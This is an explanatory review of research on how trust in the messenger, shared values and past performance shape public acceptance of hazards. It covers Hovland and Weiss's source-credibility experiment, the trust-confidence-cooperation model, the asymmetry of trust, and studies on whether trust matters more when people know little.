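# Trust in the Messenger and the Content of the Message in Communicating Hazards

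## Why might people judge the messenger instead of the message?

Risk communication is the exchange of information about health and environmental dangers among the people who study, manage and live with them. Examples include a leaflet on vaccine side effects and a public meeting about a waste dump. The field developed around disputes over nuclear power. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the field's first twenty years as a series of stages, full of "natural, even intelligent" mistakes. Throughout its history, researchers have asked how much depends on who is speaking.

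A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a pesticide, a virus, a reactor or an AI system. Risk acceptance is the willingness to live with, use or permit something that carries a risk. It differs from how large a person thinks the risk is.

Most people who have to form a view about a hazard cannot check the evidence. A toxicology result rests on animal studies, dose curves and safety margins. A reactor's safety case, the operator's documented argument that the plant is safe enough, can run to thousands of pages. A parent who reads about a pesticide residue in baby food has perhaps ten minutes and no way to test the food, but can decide whom to believe. Renn and Levine's *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication* describes trust as a way of reducing complexity, because it spares people from examining every step of somebody else's work. Trust also leaves people open to abuse, and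 they tighten their control again once they feel that someone has misused it.

### The deficit model

Many scientists and policy makers have assumed that people oppose nuclear power or genetic engineering because they lack information, and that their judgement would move towards that of the experts if they understood the science. Critics call this simpler account of public resistance the deficit model.

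Surveys show a weak link between knowing more about science and viewing it favourably. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who did better on a science quiz viewed science and technology slightly more favourably. After allowing for age, sex and education, someone one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher in knowledge was 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. General scientific knowledge had almost no link with attitudes to genetically modified food, but scores on a biology quiz had a weak one. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, looked at general attitudes to science in 144 countries. The link was positive in every country except Morocco, but still weak, at 0.158.

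Links of this size leave nearly all the differences between people unexplained. Among the other factors researchers have proposed, Allum and colleagues name trust in scientists, regulators and industry as the leading one. The example of the parent with the baby food shows why trust appealed to researchers as an explanation. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, went further and denied that public ignorance or irrationality causes conflicts over risk. Slovic saw distrust as central to these conflicts and attributed it to social and technological changes that erode trust in a participatory democracy. Later work, including the trust, confidence and cooperation (TCC) model, traces acceptance to shared values and past performance.

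According to Simis and colleagues (2016), the deficit model has survived all this partly because scientists' training leads them to expect audiences to process information rationally. The case for trust is also incomplete, because the fact that textbook knowledge explains little does not show that trust explains a lot.

### What makes a source credible

Source credibility is how believable a speaker seems to an audience. Researchers usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will tell it). A speaker can easily have one without the other. A pesticide maker's toxicologist may know more about the compound than anyone else, but a farm worker may still doubt that she would report bad news. Conversely, a campaigner may be honest but wrong about what dose is harmful.

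Renn and Levine divide trust more finely, into perceived competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and goodwill. They argue that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. People may still listen to a company that nobody considers neutral if it treats its opponents' arguments fairly, but persistent inconsistency destroys trust regardless of the speaker's other qualities. All five are the audience's judgements, and these can be wrong.

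Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment on this subject in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles, each with the name of its author or publication at the end. The articles discussed whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had one version arguing yes and another arguing no, using essentially the same facts, and either version could carry a name the students trusted or one they did not.

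The submarine article was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*. To keep the students from connecting the survey with the booklets, Hovland and Weiss presented the survey as a national opinion poll and introduced the booklets as part of a guest lecture.

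Straight after the reading, students had learned about as much from either kind of source. They answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly when the source was credible and 81.5% when it was not, a difference well within chance. But credible sources changed more opinions. Hovland and Weiss subtracted moves away from the article's conclusion from moves towards it, and found a net change in 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The gap varied by topic. On the submarine, the net change was 36.0% for the credible source and zero for the other. On the cinemas, a syndicated gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, though with only about thirty readers on each side, that reversal may be due to chance.

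The source's name also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought that its facts justified its conclusion when the source was credible and 51.2% when it was not. Among those who had disagreed or had no view, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Students' prior opinions therefore affected their judgement about as much as the source did.

When Hovland and Weiss asked again four weeks later, agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. The credible sources no longer had an advantage. This delayed gain for a distrusted source is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss explained it by distinguishing between learning a claim and accepting it. A reader learns what *Pravda* prints but doesn't accept it at first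 ("I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it"). Over time, the reader stops connecting the claim with its source but still remembers the claim. This can happen even if the reader hasn't forgotten the source, as long as the source no longer comes to mind with the claim.

Hovland and Weiss set out several of the experiment's limits. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. They were a captive audience, whereas people outside a classroom choose what to read. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so it can't show whether trusted sources raised agreement or distrusted ones lowered it. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a position immediately brings its speaker to mind, or the reverse, as with a tobacco company on smoking.

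Only the antihistamine article concerned a danger to health, and there the gap was modest, at 22.6% against 13.3%. The students rated only trustworthiness, but *Fortune* and a gossip columnist also differ in expertise about the film business, so the result reflects credibility as a whole. Pooled estimates from many later experiments give a better idea of the effect's usual size.

### When the speaker counts and when the arguments do

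Psychologists later tried to explain when audiences judge a message by its speaker. Their dual-process idea is that people form opinions in two ways. They can examine the arguments, which takes effort and some knowledge, or they can use cues that take almost no effort, such as whether the speaker is an expert, likeable, or on their side. People rely on cues when they cannot examine the arguments or do not care to.

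Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, gave participants a persuasive message containing either two or six arguments, from a communicator who was either likeable or not. Some participants expected to discuss the topic at a later session and so had a reason to think about it. Six arguments persuaded them more than two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the communicator's likeability but not by the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of the source in a message that opposed students' own views. The strength of the arguments mattered more than the source's expertise when the issue affected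 the students personally, and less when it did not.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute that there are two processes. They credit the two-process idea with explaining why the same expert persuades in one setting and fails in another, but propose a single process in which a speaker's identity is one more piece of evidence. A large multi-laboratory project also failed to reproduce a related finding, that good arguments work best on people who enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that a revised procedure did reproduce it at nine sites with 1,219 participants, though the effect was much smaller than before. That finding concerns arguments, not speakers, so it bears more on the theory than on the messenger's role.

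The theory is also hard to apply to hazards. Someone who lives beside a reactor cares a great deal about its safety but cannot assess the safety case. According to the theory, this person should weigh the arguments because they care, but should also rely on their judgment of the speaker because they cannot assess those arguments. The two experiments from the early 1980s do not show which effect is stronger, because they varied how much students cared but used arguments the students could follow.

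### What the studies measure

"Acceptance" covers several outcomes that people often treat as one. Perceived risk is how likely or how bad someone thinks the harm would be. Acceptance in the narrow sense is whether they would live with the thing. Policy support is whether they want the government to permit, fund or ban it, and behaviour is what they do, such as taking the vaccine, buying the food or moving house. A messenger may change one of these without changing the others.

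Perceived risk does not reliably predict acceptance. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, a 2026 survey, found that people who saw more risk in medical AI were not necessarily less willing to accept it, perhaps because they also saw benefits. People may also reject a risk that seems small if they think it is unfair. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) counts fairness alongside perceived risk and trust, since people also ask who bears the burden, who benefits and who made the decision.

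Trust can raise or lower perceived risk, depending on what the trusted party says. Most studies find that people with more trust see less risk. But in a Taiwanese study of avian influenza, *Relationships among Trust in Messages, Risk Perception, and Risk Reduction Preferences*, consumers who trusted the information more saw more risk, with a correlation of 0.31, and were readier to protect themselves. That makes sense if the information was a warning. The study's measure of trust combined the credibility of the source with the quality of the arguments, so the correlation does not distinguish trust in the messenger from trust in the message.

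### Correlation, experiment and the size of an effect

Much of the evidence on trust cannot show whether trust causes acceptance. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* (2025) surveyed three towns near the Fukushima nuclear plant and found that residents who trusted the information about a local storage site were much more likely to accept the site. The researchers could not tell which came first. Trust may have led residents to accept the site, or residents who had already accepted it, for the jobs or to be done with the matter, may have come to think better of the people in charge. A single feeling for or against nuclear power may also have produced both the trust and the acceptance. This is the associationist view, on which trust, perceived risk and acceptance all express one underlying attitude.

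Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group. Siegrist also found that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect, and called for more experiments. The same caution applies to the deficit model's small correlations between knowledge of science and attitudes toward it. Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that people who like science may choose to learn more about it.

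In an experiment, researchers randomly assign which name each participant sees. The groups then start out alike on average, so if they read the same text, a difference in their opinions afterwards comes from the name. This is far better evidence of cause than any survey correlation. It does not show which attribute of the source mattered, however, because replacing Oppenheimer with *Pravda* changes the expertise, honesty and politics all at once. Most such experiments also involve a single reading, while trust in a regulator or a company may take years to form.

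To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often report the standardised difference, written *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Suppose two groups read the same statement on a pesticide, attributed to a university for one group and to the manufacturer for the other, and rate the pesticide's use from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (acceptable). The university group's average is 54 and the manufacturer group's is 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the university group would give a higher rating than one from the manufacturer group about 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2,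 and about 64% of the time at 0.5. Small effects can still matter in a large population. If half the public would accept something, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to about 58%.

### The strong thesis and its weaker relatives

The strong thesis is that the messenger matters more than the content to whether people accept a risk. Testing it requires an experiment that varies both the source and the quality of the evidence, then compares the two effects. Hovland and Weiss varied the source and kept the facts nearly constant, so their result cannot settle the question. Even when a study varies both, the result depends on how much the researchers vary each one. To Americans in 1951, Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in credibility about as much as two sources could, and a contrast that wide will almost always have a larger effect than a slight improvement in the arguments.

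Several weaker claims are easily mistaken for the claim that people judge the messenger instead of the message. Hovland and Weiss showed that the source makes some difference. Surveys like the one near Fukushima show that trust and acceptance go together. The small correlations with knowledge suggest that facts alone seldom decide the matter, and the dual-process experiments suggest that the speaker counts for more when the audience is not weighing the arguments. All of these could be true even if the stronger claim is false. For instance, distrust of a speaker may lead people to reject a sound warning, even if trust in a speaker does little to make a weak one convincing.

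## How do shared values and past performance lead people to accept a risk?

People who cannot check a safety case still have to decide whether to rely on those who vouch for it. According to the TCC model, they may do so because they believe an institution shares their values or because they know it has done the job well before. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a trust and confidence model*, developed the model from a review of earlier research and tested it on public attitudes to electromagnetic fields, such as those from mobile phones.

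Three everyday words have narrow meanings in this model. Social trust is a willingness to rely on the people who manage a hazard because they seem to share one's values. Confidence is the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should. Cooperation is what people do or tolerate as a result, such as allowing a phone mast in the neighbourhood or following an agency's advice. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, also count it as cooperation when people tell a researcher that they trust the agency.

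### From shared values to social trust

The account of social trust comes from earlier work on "salient value similarity", which Cvetkovich and Winter (2007) describe in detail in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*. A situation first brings certain values to mind. These salient values are a person's view of what the response to a problem should achieve and how, so they depend on what the person thinks the problem is. A parent may think of protecting infants when reading about pesticide residues in baby food, but of farmers' livelihoods when reading about farms going bankrupt.

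The parent then infers the regulator's values from what its officials have said and done, or from a general picture of bureaucrats. The parent trusts the regulator if those values match their own and distrusts it if they clash. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* treats this comparison as a judgment about whether the officials would act as the parent would. Because the relevant values change with the situation, a parent can trust a regulator on residues but distrust it on farm subsidies. Honesty about motives is often one of the relevant values, so people tend to distrust an agency that seems to be hiding its motives.

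Cvetkovich and Winter regard trust as mainly a social emotion, a quick reaction to someone who seems to be "one of us". Twyman and colleagues are more cautious, because they think people could compare values with little emotion, although values themselves include feelings about how to live. The disagreement affects how to study trust. Cvetkovich and Winter expect people to reason more deliberately when a researcher asks them to explain their trust, so a questionnaire may miss the quick reaction that guides them in daily life.

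For *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) surveyed University of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers were consistent with a model in which shared values lead to trust in the people and institutions behind a technology, and this trust leads people to see greater benefits and lower risks in it.

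The same survey may help to explain why people who see a technology as useful also tend to see it as safe, although plenty of technologies are both useful and dangerous. When Siegrist and colleagues held trust constant, the link between perceived risks and perceived benefits weakened, as one would expect if trust affects both. If trust had a correlation of 0.5 with perceived benefits and −0.5 with perceived risks, and nothing else connected benefits and risks, they would still have a correlation of −0.25 with each other. But the associationist view would also predict that the link weakens when trust is held constant.

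Twyman and colleagues cite two 1999 studies by Earle and Cvetkovich, which found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between people's trust in a nuclear waste agency and how far they thought it shared their values. These correlations are high for survey research, perhaps partly because respondents had to say whether the agency "supports my views" or "thinks like me", and few people who distrust an agency would say yes. Cvetkovich and Winter list further support from studies of old-growth forests, wildfire prevention, suspected cancer clusters and the Y2K computer bug.

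A 2017 survey, *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, suggests that whom people trust also matters. Its statistical model treated shared values as a source of trust. Residents who trusted their local government saw less flood risk in their municipality (an estimated effect of −0.41), while those who trusted emergency volunteers saw slightly more (0.16). Perhaps residents rely on the government to prevent floods and on volunteers to help when floods happen. Trust in local government was almost unrelated to how people saw the risk from climate change (0.02).

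### From past performance to confidence

People can have confidence in an institution without having an opinion about its values. In Cvetkovich and Winter's example, most airline passengers rely on safety regulations, crew training and security checks, and begin to judge people's characters only when those protections seem to have failed. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many passengers started to scrutinise one another, and on one flight passengers refused to fly until someone they distrusted got off.

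Cvetkovich and Winter treat a good record as one of several "relational assurances", along with enforced laws, fair procedures and accountability. The auction site eBay, for example, persuaded strangers to trade by publishing buyers' ratings of sellers and offering accounts that held payment until the buyer was satisfied. Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, also attributes confidence to past behaviour, constraints on future behaviour, or both. On this view, even a regulator with no record could inspire confidence if the courts can hold it to its duties.

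However, social trust can affect how people interpret a record of past performance. When a food regulator recalls a contaminated product, for example, the recall may show that its inspectors are alert or that they were slow to notice the problem. According to the TCC model, people who think the regulator shares their values are more likely to interpret its record favorably. They may excuse even an outright failure as bad luck or an honest mistake, while people who distrust the regulator may see it as proof of what they suspected.

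Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher based this part of the model on research into how people form impressions of one another, where information about morality tends to outweigh information about performance. One reason may be that character shows what a person will use their abilities for. A skilled official who wants to help a manufacturer hide residues is more dangerous than a clumsy one with the same aim. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, describe judging character as judging whether someone intends to benefit or harm others. They also suggest that assurances in the situation may substitute for good character. Strict outside audits might then lead people to make use of a regulator's competence even if they doubt its intentions.

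### The survey on electromagnetic fields

The 2003 test used a telephone survey, carried out the year before, of a random sample of 1,313 Swiss residents aged 18 to 74. Separate groups of questions measured trust, confidence and the other parts of the model. Cooperation included being willing to accept electromagnetic fields in the neighbourhood. Siegrist and colleagues analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a method that estimates all the links in a proposed model together and checks how well they reproduce the correlations in the data. In simplified form, the links are:

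confidence = *a* × perceived performance + *b* × social trust

cooperation = *c* × social trust + *d* × confidence

Each letter stands for the strength of one link, or path. Trust affects cooperation directly (*c*) and by raising confidence (*b* × *d*). Performance affects cooperation only through confidence (*a* × *d*).

Both trust and confidence contributed to cooperation, and the model fitted the data very well after minor modifications. But the link between past performance and confidence (*a*) was weak, and trust had a direct effect on confidence (*b*). Twyman and colleagues consider both results anomalies. They take the model to mean that trust changes how people interpret past performance, whereas a direct effect means that trust raises confidence regardless of past performance.

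Siegrist and colleagues suggested that respondents were too unfamiliar with electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's past performance, so they relied on trust instead. Earle and Siegrist tested this explanation in 2006 by asking about one familiar risk and one unfamiliar risk. Twyman and colleagues report that the link between performance and confidence (*a*) was stronger for the familiar risk, but that the weak link for the unfamiliar risk was the one between confidence and cooperation (*d*). The effect of a good record on cooperation is *a* × *d*, so it will usually be small whichever link is weak.

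The good fit supports the model only moderately, because the researchers modified the model after seeing the data, and a version with some arrows reversed can often fit the same correlations equally well. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a technical report from 2021, describes the causal effect of trust on confidence as the most important point in the TCC model, although a single survey cannot establish that effect.

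Earle's 2010 review compared research on risk with the consensus view of trust in other fields. That view distinguishes relational trust, which depends on the relationship between the two parties, from calculative trust, which the TCC model calls confidence. Earle concluded that most studies of trust in risk management were at least partly consistent with this distinction. This conclusion is modest, because a study can be consistent with a distinction without having tested it.

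Researchers also disagree about what "trust" and "confidence" mean. Twyman and colleagues refer to trust in motives and trust in competence, while *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, a 2022 study of self-driving cars, uses "integrity" and "competence". Chrysochoidis, Strada and Krystallis (2009), in *Public trust in institutions and information sources*, reviewed 27 studies and found no consistent concept of trust. Siegrist (2010), in *Trust and Confidence*, discussed the difficulty of telling the two concepts apart in research.

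Some disagreements about how much trust matters may come from comparing different situations. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, argue that the relationship between trust and perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important people consider the issue and how much they think they know about it. They reject both the claim that the two are closely related and the claim that trust hardly matters.

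### An experiment with accurate and inaccurate advisers

Twyman and colleagues tested the model with an experiment instead of a survey. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, including hang-gliding, mining, riding a motorbike and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw estimates from two advisers, a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true figure, and the other's had a standard deviation of 20%. For the first 16 activities, the students saw the true figure after giving their own estimate, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate, but they got no feedback for the other 16.

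The experiment also varied whether the advisers seemed to share the students' values. At the start, students agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They then saw a photograph of each adviser with a short text about the adviser's values. One adviser had given the same five answers as the student, and the other the opposite answers. One photograph showed someone of the student's own sex and age group, and the other showed someone of the opposite sex and a different age group.

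Twyman and colleagues measured trust in two ways. Revealed trust was how far the students' estimates followed one adviser more than the other, and stated trust came from ratings at the end. On both measures, 0.5 meant equal trust in the two advisers, and higher scores meant more trust in the more accurate one. Revealed trust averaged 0.61 when the government agency was more accurate and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Stated trust averaged 0.57 and 0.55 in the same two cases.

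The students had therefore noticed which adviser was better, but they made surprisingly little use of that knowledge. When two sources make independent errors, the best average weights each source by one over the square of its typical error. An adviser whose typical error is a quarter of the other's should get 16 times the weight, or about 94% of the total.

Students also trusted an adviser more if the adviser shared their values, and the effect appeared in both measures. Because Twyman and colleagues controlled which adviser shared the student's values, this is better evidence of cause than the survey correlations. But the students may not have been responding to salient values, since opinions about money and politics have little to do with the death rate from scuba diving. They may have preferred people like themselves. Sharing the student's sex and age group also increased trust, but by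 less. When Twyman and colleagues repeated the questionnaire from the nuclear waste studies, the correlation between perceived similarity and stated trust was only 0.25 in one group and 0.30 in the other. They suggest that the much wider range of hazards may explain the drop.

The TCC model allows for people to judge inaccuracy less harshly in an adviser who shares their values. Twyman and colleagues found no sign of this among students, but their design could hardly have detected it. Each student had one adviser with similar values and one with opposite values, and the analysis used only the relative trust between them. Leniency towards the like-minded adviser would therefore have looked like a larger effect of shared values. The errors were also small numerical ones that harmed nobody and were nobody's fault, so they are a poor stand-in for a regulator's failure to stop a contaminated product.

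The gap between revealed and stated trust has two possible explanations. People may rely on an adviser partly by intuition and be only partly aware of how much they do. Or the ratings may be a cruder measure, since students gave only five for each adviser, from memory, while revealed trust came from 16 separate judgements. In either case, a survey that asks people whom they trust may understate how much they respond to a good record.

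### Two food regulators

Suppose a parent has to decide whether to accept the level of pesticide that a regulator allows in baby food. In one country, the regulator has caught every contaminated batch for ten years, but its director talks mostly about cheap food and competitive farms. In another, the regulator puts infants first, as the parent does, but it missed a contaminated batch last month.

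The parent has little trust in the efficient regulator but rates its performance as good, while perhaps suspecting that a regulator so close to the farmers has not been looking very hard. The parent trusts the like-minded regulator much more and rates its performance as bad, but judges it less harshly in the belief that its inspectors were doing their best. The two equations show how these judgements combine. Let trust and performance each be +1 when favourable, 0 when neutral and −1 when unfavourable. The strengths of the links below are invented for illustration.

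Suppose that, for an unfamiliar hazard, performance has a weak effect on confidence (*a* = 0.3), trust has a stronger effect on confidence (*b* = 0.4), and cooperation depends on both trust (*c* = 0.4) and confidence (*d* = 0.3). Confidence in the efficient regulator is then 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, despite its ten good years, and cooperation with it is −0.4 − 0.03 = −0.43. Cooperation with the like-minded regulator is +0.43, despite its failure.

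For a familiar hazard, suppose instead that confidence depends mostly on performance (*a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.1) and cooperation depends mostly on confidence (*c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.6). The efficient regulator then scores +0.16 for cooperation, and the like-minded one scores −0.16.

| | Efficient regulator | Like-minded regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | −1 | +1 |
| Perceived performance | +1 | −1 |
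| Cooperation, unfamiliar hazard | −0.43 | +0.43 |
| Cooperation, familiar hazard | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Which regulator the parent will accept therefore depends on how strong the links in the model are, and researchers have to measure that for each hazard and group of people. The example also treats a good record and a failure as equal and opposite, although one failure may outweigh years of good work.

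### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which is known as the asymmetry principle. Part of the evidence came from a survey described in Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. Respondents read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each one, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news generally lowered trust by more than good news raised it. *Vulnerability or resilience* (2023) describes a second kind of evidence, in which participants rated character traits. They thought that a good reputation takes many good deeds to earn and is easily lost, while a bad one is quick to acquire and hard to lose.

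Slovic also argued that events that damage trust are more visible than events that build it, and that people usually find bad news more believable than good news. But people in the survey were predicting their reactions to imaginary events, and such predictions can be wrong. It is also hard to judge when good and bad news are equal in size, because an accident reveals much more about a plant than a year without one.

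Suppose that a serious accident happens in one year in 1,000 at a well-run plant and one year in 50 at a badly run plant. A resident who is 90% sure that the local plant is well run should be 90.2% sure after a year without an accident, but only 31% sure after an accident. The resident would then need more than 150 years without an accident to be 90% sure again. A perfectly logical person would therefore lose trust much faster than they gained it, even without any special sensitivity to bad news.

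*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) offers a similar explanation for experiments on advice. People who trust an adviser expect every estimate to be close to the truth, so one bad estimate gives them reason for doubt. People who distrust an adviser expect the estimates to vary widely and some to be accurate, so a good estimate changes little. The paper describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants reduced the weight they gave an adviser who went from accurate to average by more than they increased it for one who went from inaccurate to average. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, also reported results consistent with this asymmetry, from 393 student nurses who read about risks at work.

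After an adviser stops making errors, people's stated trust may recover more slowly than their behavior. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 experiment, participants received advice from an AI system that made errors for a while and then stopped making them. Their performance with the system and their reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their stated trust did not.

Prior attitudes also limit the asymmetry. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply in which both the type of news and people's initial trust in the industry mattered. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) describes similar evidence from Poortinga and Pidgeon, who found that people inclined to accept biotechnology reacted less negatively to bad news about it than people who already opposed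 it. This is close to the TCC model's claim that trust affects how people interpret past performance. A regulator the public trusts may survive a failure that would ruin one people already distrusted.

James and Marks cite White and Eiser's finding that people react less negatively to bad news when it is vague or when they see little danger to life or health. People should therefore react less negatively to a report that a plant's safety culture needs improvement than to a report that a named valve failed and released radioactive gas.

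James and Marks looked for the asymmetry in British public opinion, using surveys from 1996, 1999 and 2002. In the late 1990s, newspapers reported a scientist's claim that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats, and a laboratory study suggesting that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch butterflies. In 2000, farmers learned that they had sown unapproved modified seed. The share of people with confidence in those who develop and regulate biotechnology fell from 40.2% in 1996 to 34.4% in 1999, then rose to 50.3% in 2002. James and Marks had expected a slower recovery, and suggest that knowledge of science and people's existing attitudes may explain the rebound.

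The rebound counts against a simple version of the asymmetry principle but does not refute it. Press coverage became more positive after 1999, and the feared harms to health had not appeared, so the public had received good news as well as bad. The principle is about how much each event adds to trust or takes away from it, and national surveys three years apart cannot show that.

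## When does trust take the place of knowledge about a technology?

In the TCC model, people rely on a hazard's managers if those managers seem to share their values or have a good record. People who understand the hazard well may not need to rely on anyone. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that trust affects how people see a hazard only when they know little about it. For example, a parent who knows nothing about pesticides would infer their risks and benefits from trust in their regulators, while an agricultural chemist would judge the pesticides directly, regardless of trust.

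Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, use a Sunday walk to illustrate when people rely on trust. On an August afternoon with some blue sky, the walker leaves the umbrella at home without asking anyone. In April, when showers can arrive quickly, the same walker checks the weather forecast. The decision to take an umbrella then depends partly on whether the forecaster seems able and willing to give an accurate forecast.

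### Ninety-one students and 25 hazards

Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 students at an American university to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities on four seven-point scales: how risky each was for American society, how beneficial it was, how much they knew about its risks and benefits, and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating it. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), which later repeated the study, lists these questions.

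Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that trust correlated strongly with both perceived risks and perceived benefits for hazards the students knew little about. They found no significant correlations for hazards the students knew well.

With 91 people, however, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation for a well-known hazard were 0.15, it would fall short of significance in about seven of every ten samples this size. The study therefore gives some evidence that trust matters more for unfamiliar hazards, but it cannot show that trust stops mattering for familiar ones.

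Some problems would have remained even with a larger sample. People tend to know most about hazards they meet every day and can partly control, such as cycling, so an apparent effect of knowledge may be an effect of control. The students also rated their own knowledge, and their ratings may not match what they actually knew. Finally, a question about confidence in regulators comes closer to what the TCC model calls confidence than to social trust.

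### Gene technology and nanotechnology

In 1999, Siegrist reported a strong relationship between trust and perceived risk in a model of how people accept gene technology. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, attributes the strength of this relationship to the questionnaire. Siegrist measured both trust and risk with attitude statements, whereas most researchers asked for separate ratings of each. People tend to answer similar questions similarly, and Sjöberg reports that a later study confirmed this explanation. Few people understand gene technology well, so a strong relationship would fit the knowledge hypothesis. But testing the hypothesis requires a comparison with people who know more or hazards that are better understood.

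Researchers have surveyed both the public and scientists about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, so the two groups can be roughly compared. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports that members of the public with the most trust in scientists saw less risk from nanomaterials on all six measures, which covered health in general and five kinds of product. This held after the researchers allowed for age, gender and familiarity with nanotechnology. Trust in the health department was associated with lower perceived risk on every measure except pesticides.

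Even specialists may have to trust others when they judge a technology's risks, since a chemist who designs a nanoparticle may know little about how factories handle it. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes a European study in which the public's judgements of risk reflected social trust, perceived benefits and general views about technology, while nanotechnology scientists' judgements reflected only social trust. But *Scientists versus Regulators*, a survey of experts, found that trust in government agencies did not predict how risky the experts thought nanomaterials were.

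Other researchers have tested directly whether trust matters more to people who feel they know less. According to Pauer and colleagues, three studies by See in 2009 found this pattern in support for policies on student loans and pollution. Sailer and colleagues found it in 2022 in how far people said they followed COVID-19 safety measures, but not in panic behaviour. Three studies on COVID-19, meat consumption and climate change, by some of the researchers who did the 2024 replication, did not find it. Pauer and colleagues did not test the hypothesis on protective equipment, but it is plausible there. In their example, a buyer who cannot test an unfamiliar type of face mask may rely on a label from a trusted source.

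### A much larger replication

Pauer and colleagues asked 1,070 people the original questions, almost word for word. Most were students in Germany and the Netherlands, and 446 were online workers in the United States. The researchers added eight hazards to the original 25 and preregistered their main analysis. Participants rated their own knowledge highest for smoking (5.77 on the seven-point scale) and lowest for the insecticide DDT (2.24).

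People who trusted the authorities more again tended to see less risk. A rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.15 standard deviations when people rated their knowledge as low, and 0.18 when they rated it as high. Under the hypothesis, the fall should be larger when knowledge is low. For perceived benefits, knowledge made no significant difference. The results were much the same when Pauer and colleagues used only the original 25 hazards and the original method of analysis.

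Feeling informed seems to have made almost no difference on average, since a gap of 0.03 is too small to suggest that knowledge makes people noticeably more dependent on trust. Results varied by hazard, with asteroid impacts fitting the original hypothesis and bicycles showing the reverse. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people have come to depend less on authorities since the internet gave them direct access to information. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

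They also propose that people rely on trust when they lack control. Trust was more strongly linked to perceived risk when people felt they had little personal control over a hazard (−0.13) than when they felt they had more (−0.10). That difference is also tiny, and it comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test. But if the proposal is right, it would explain why experts might still depend on trust. A nuclear engineer who lives near a reactor understands the danger better than the neighbours do, but has no more control over how carefully the staff run it. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* makes a similar distinction between risks that people take themselves and risks that others control.

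The same paper still describes trust as a cue for people who lack detailed technical knowledge. Other recent work cannot settle whether that is right. The 2025 survey near Fukushima, for example, found that trust and acceptance were correlated, but it did not examine what residents knew about radiation. Pooled experiments on persuasion do find that the source has its largest effects on unfamiliar topics, so the hypothesis may describe people's responses to new messages better than their settled opinions.

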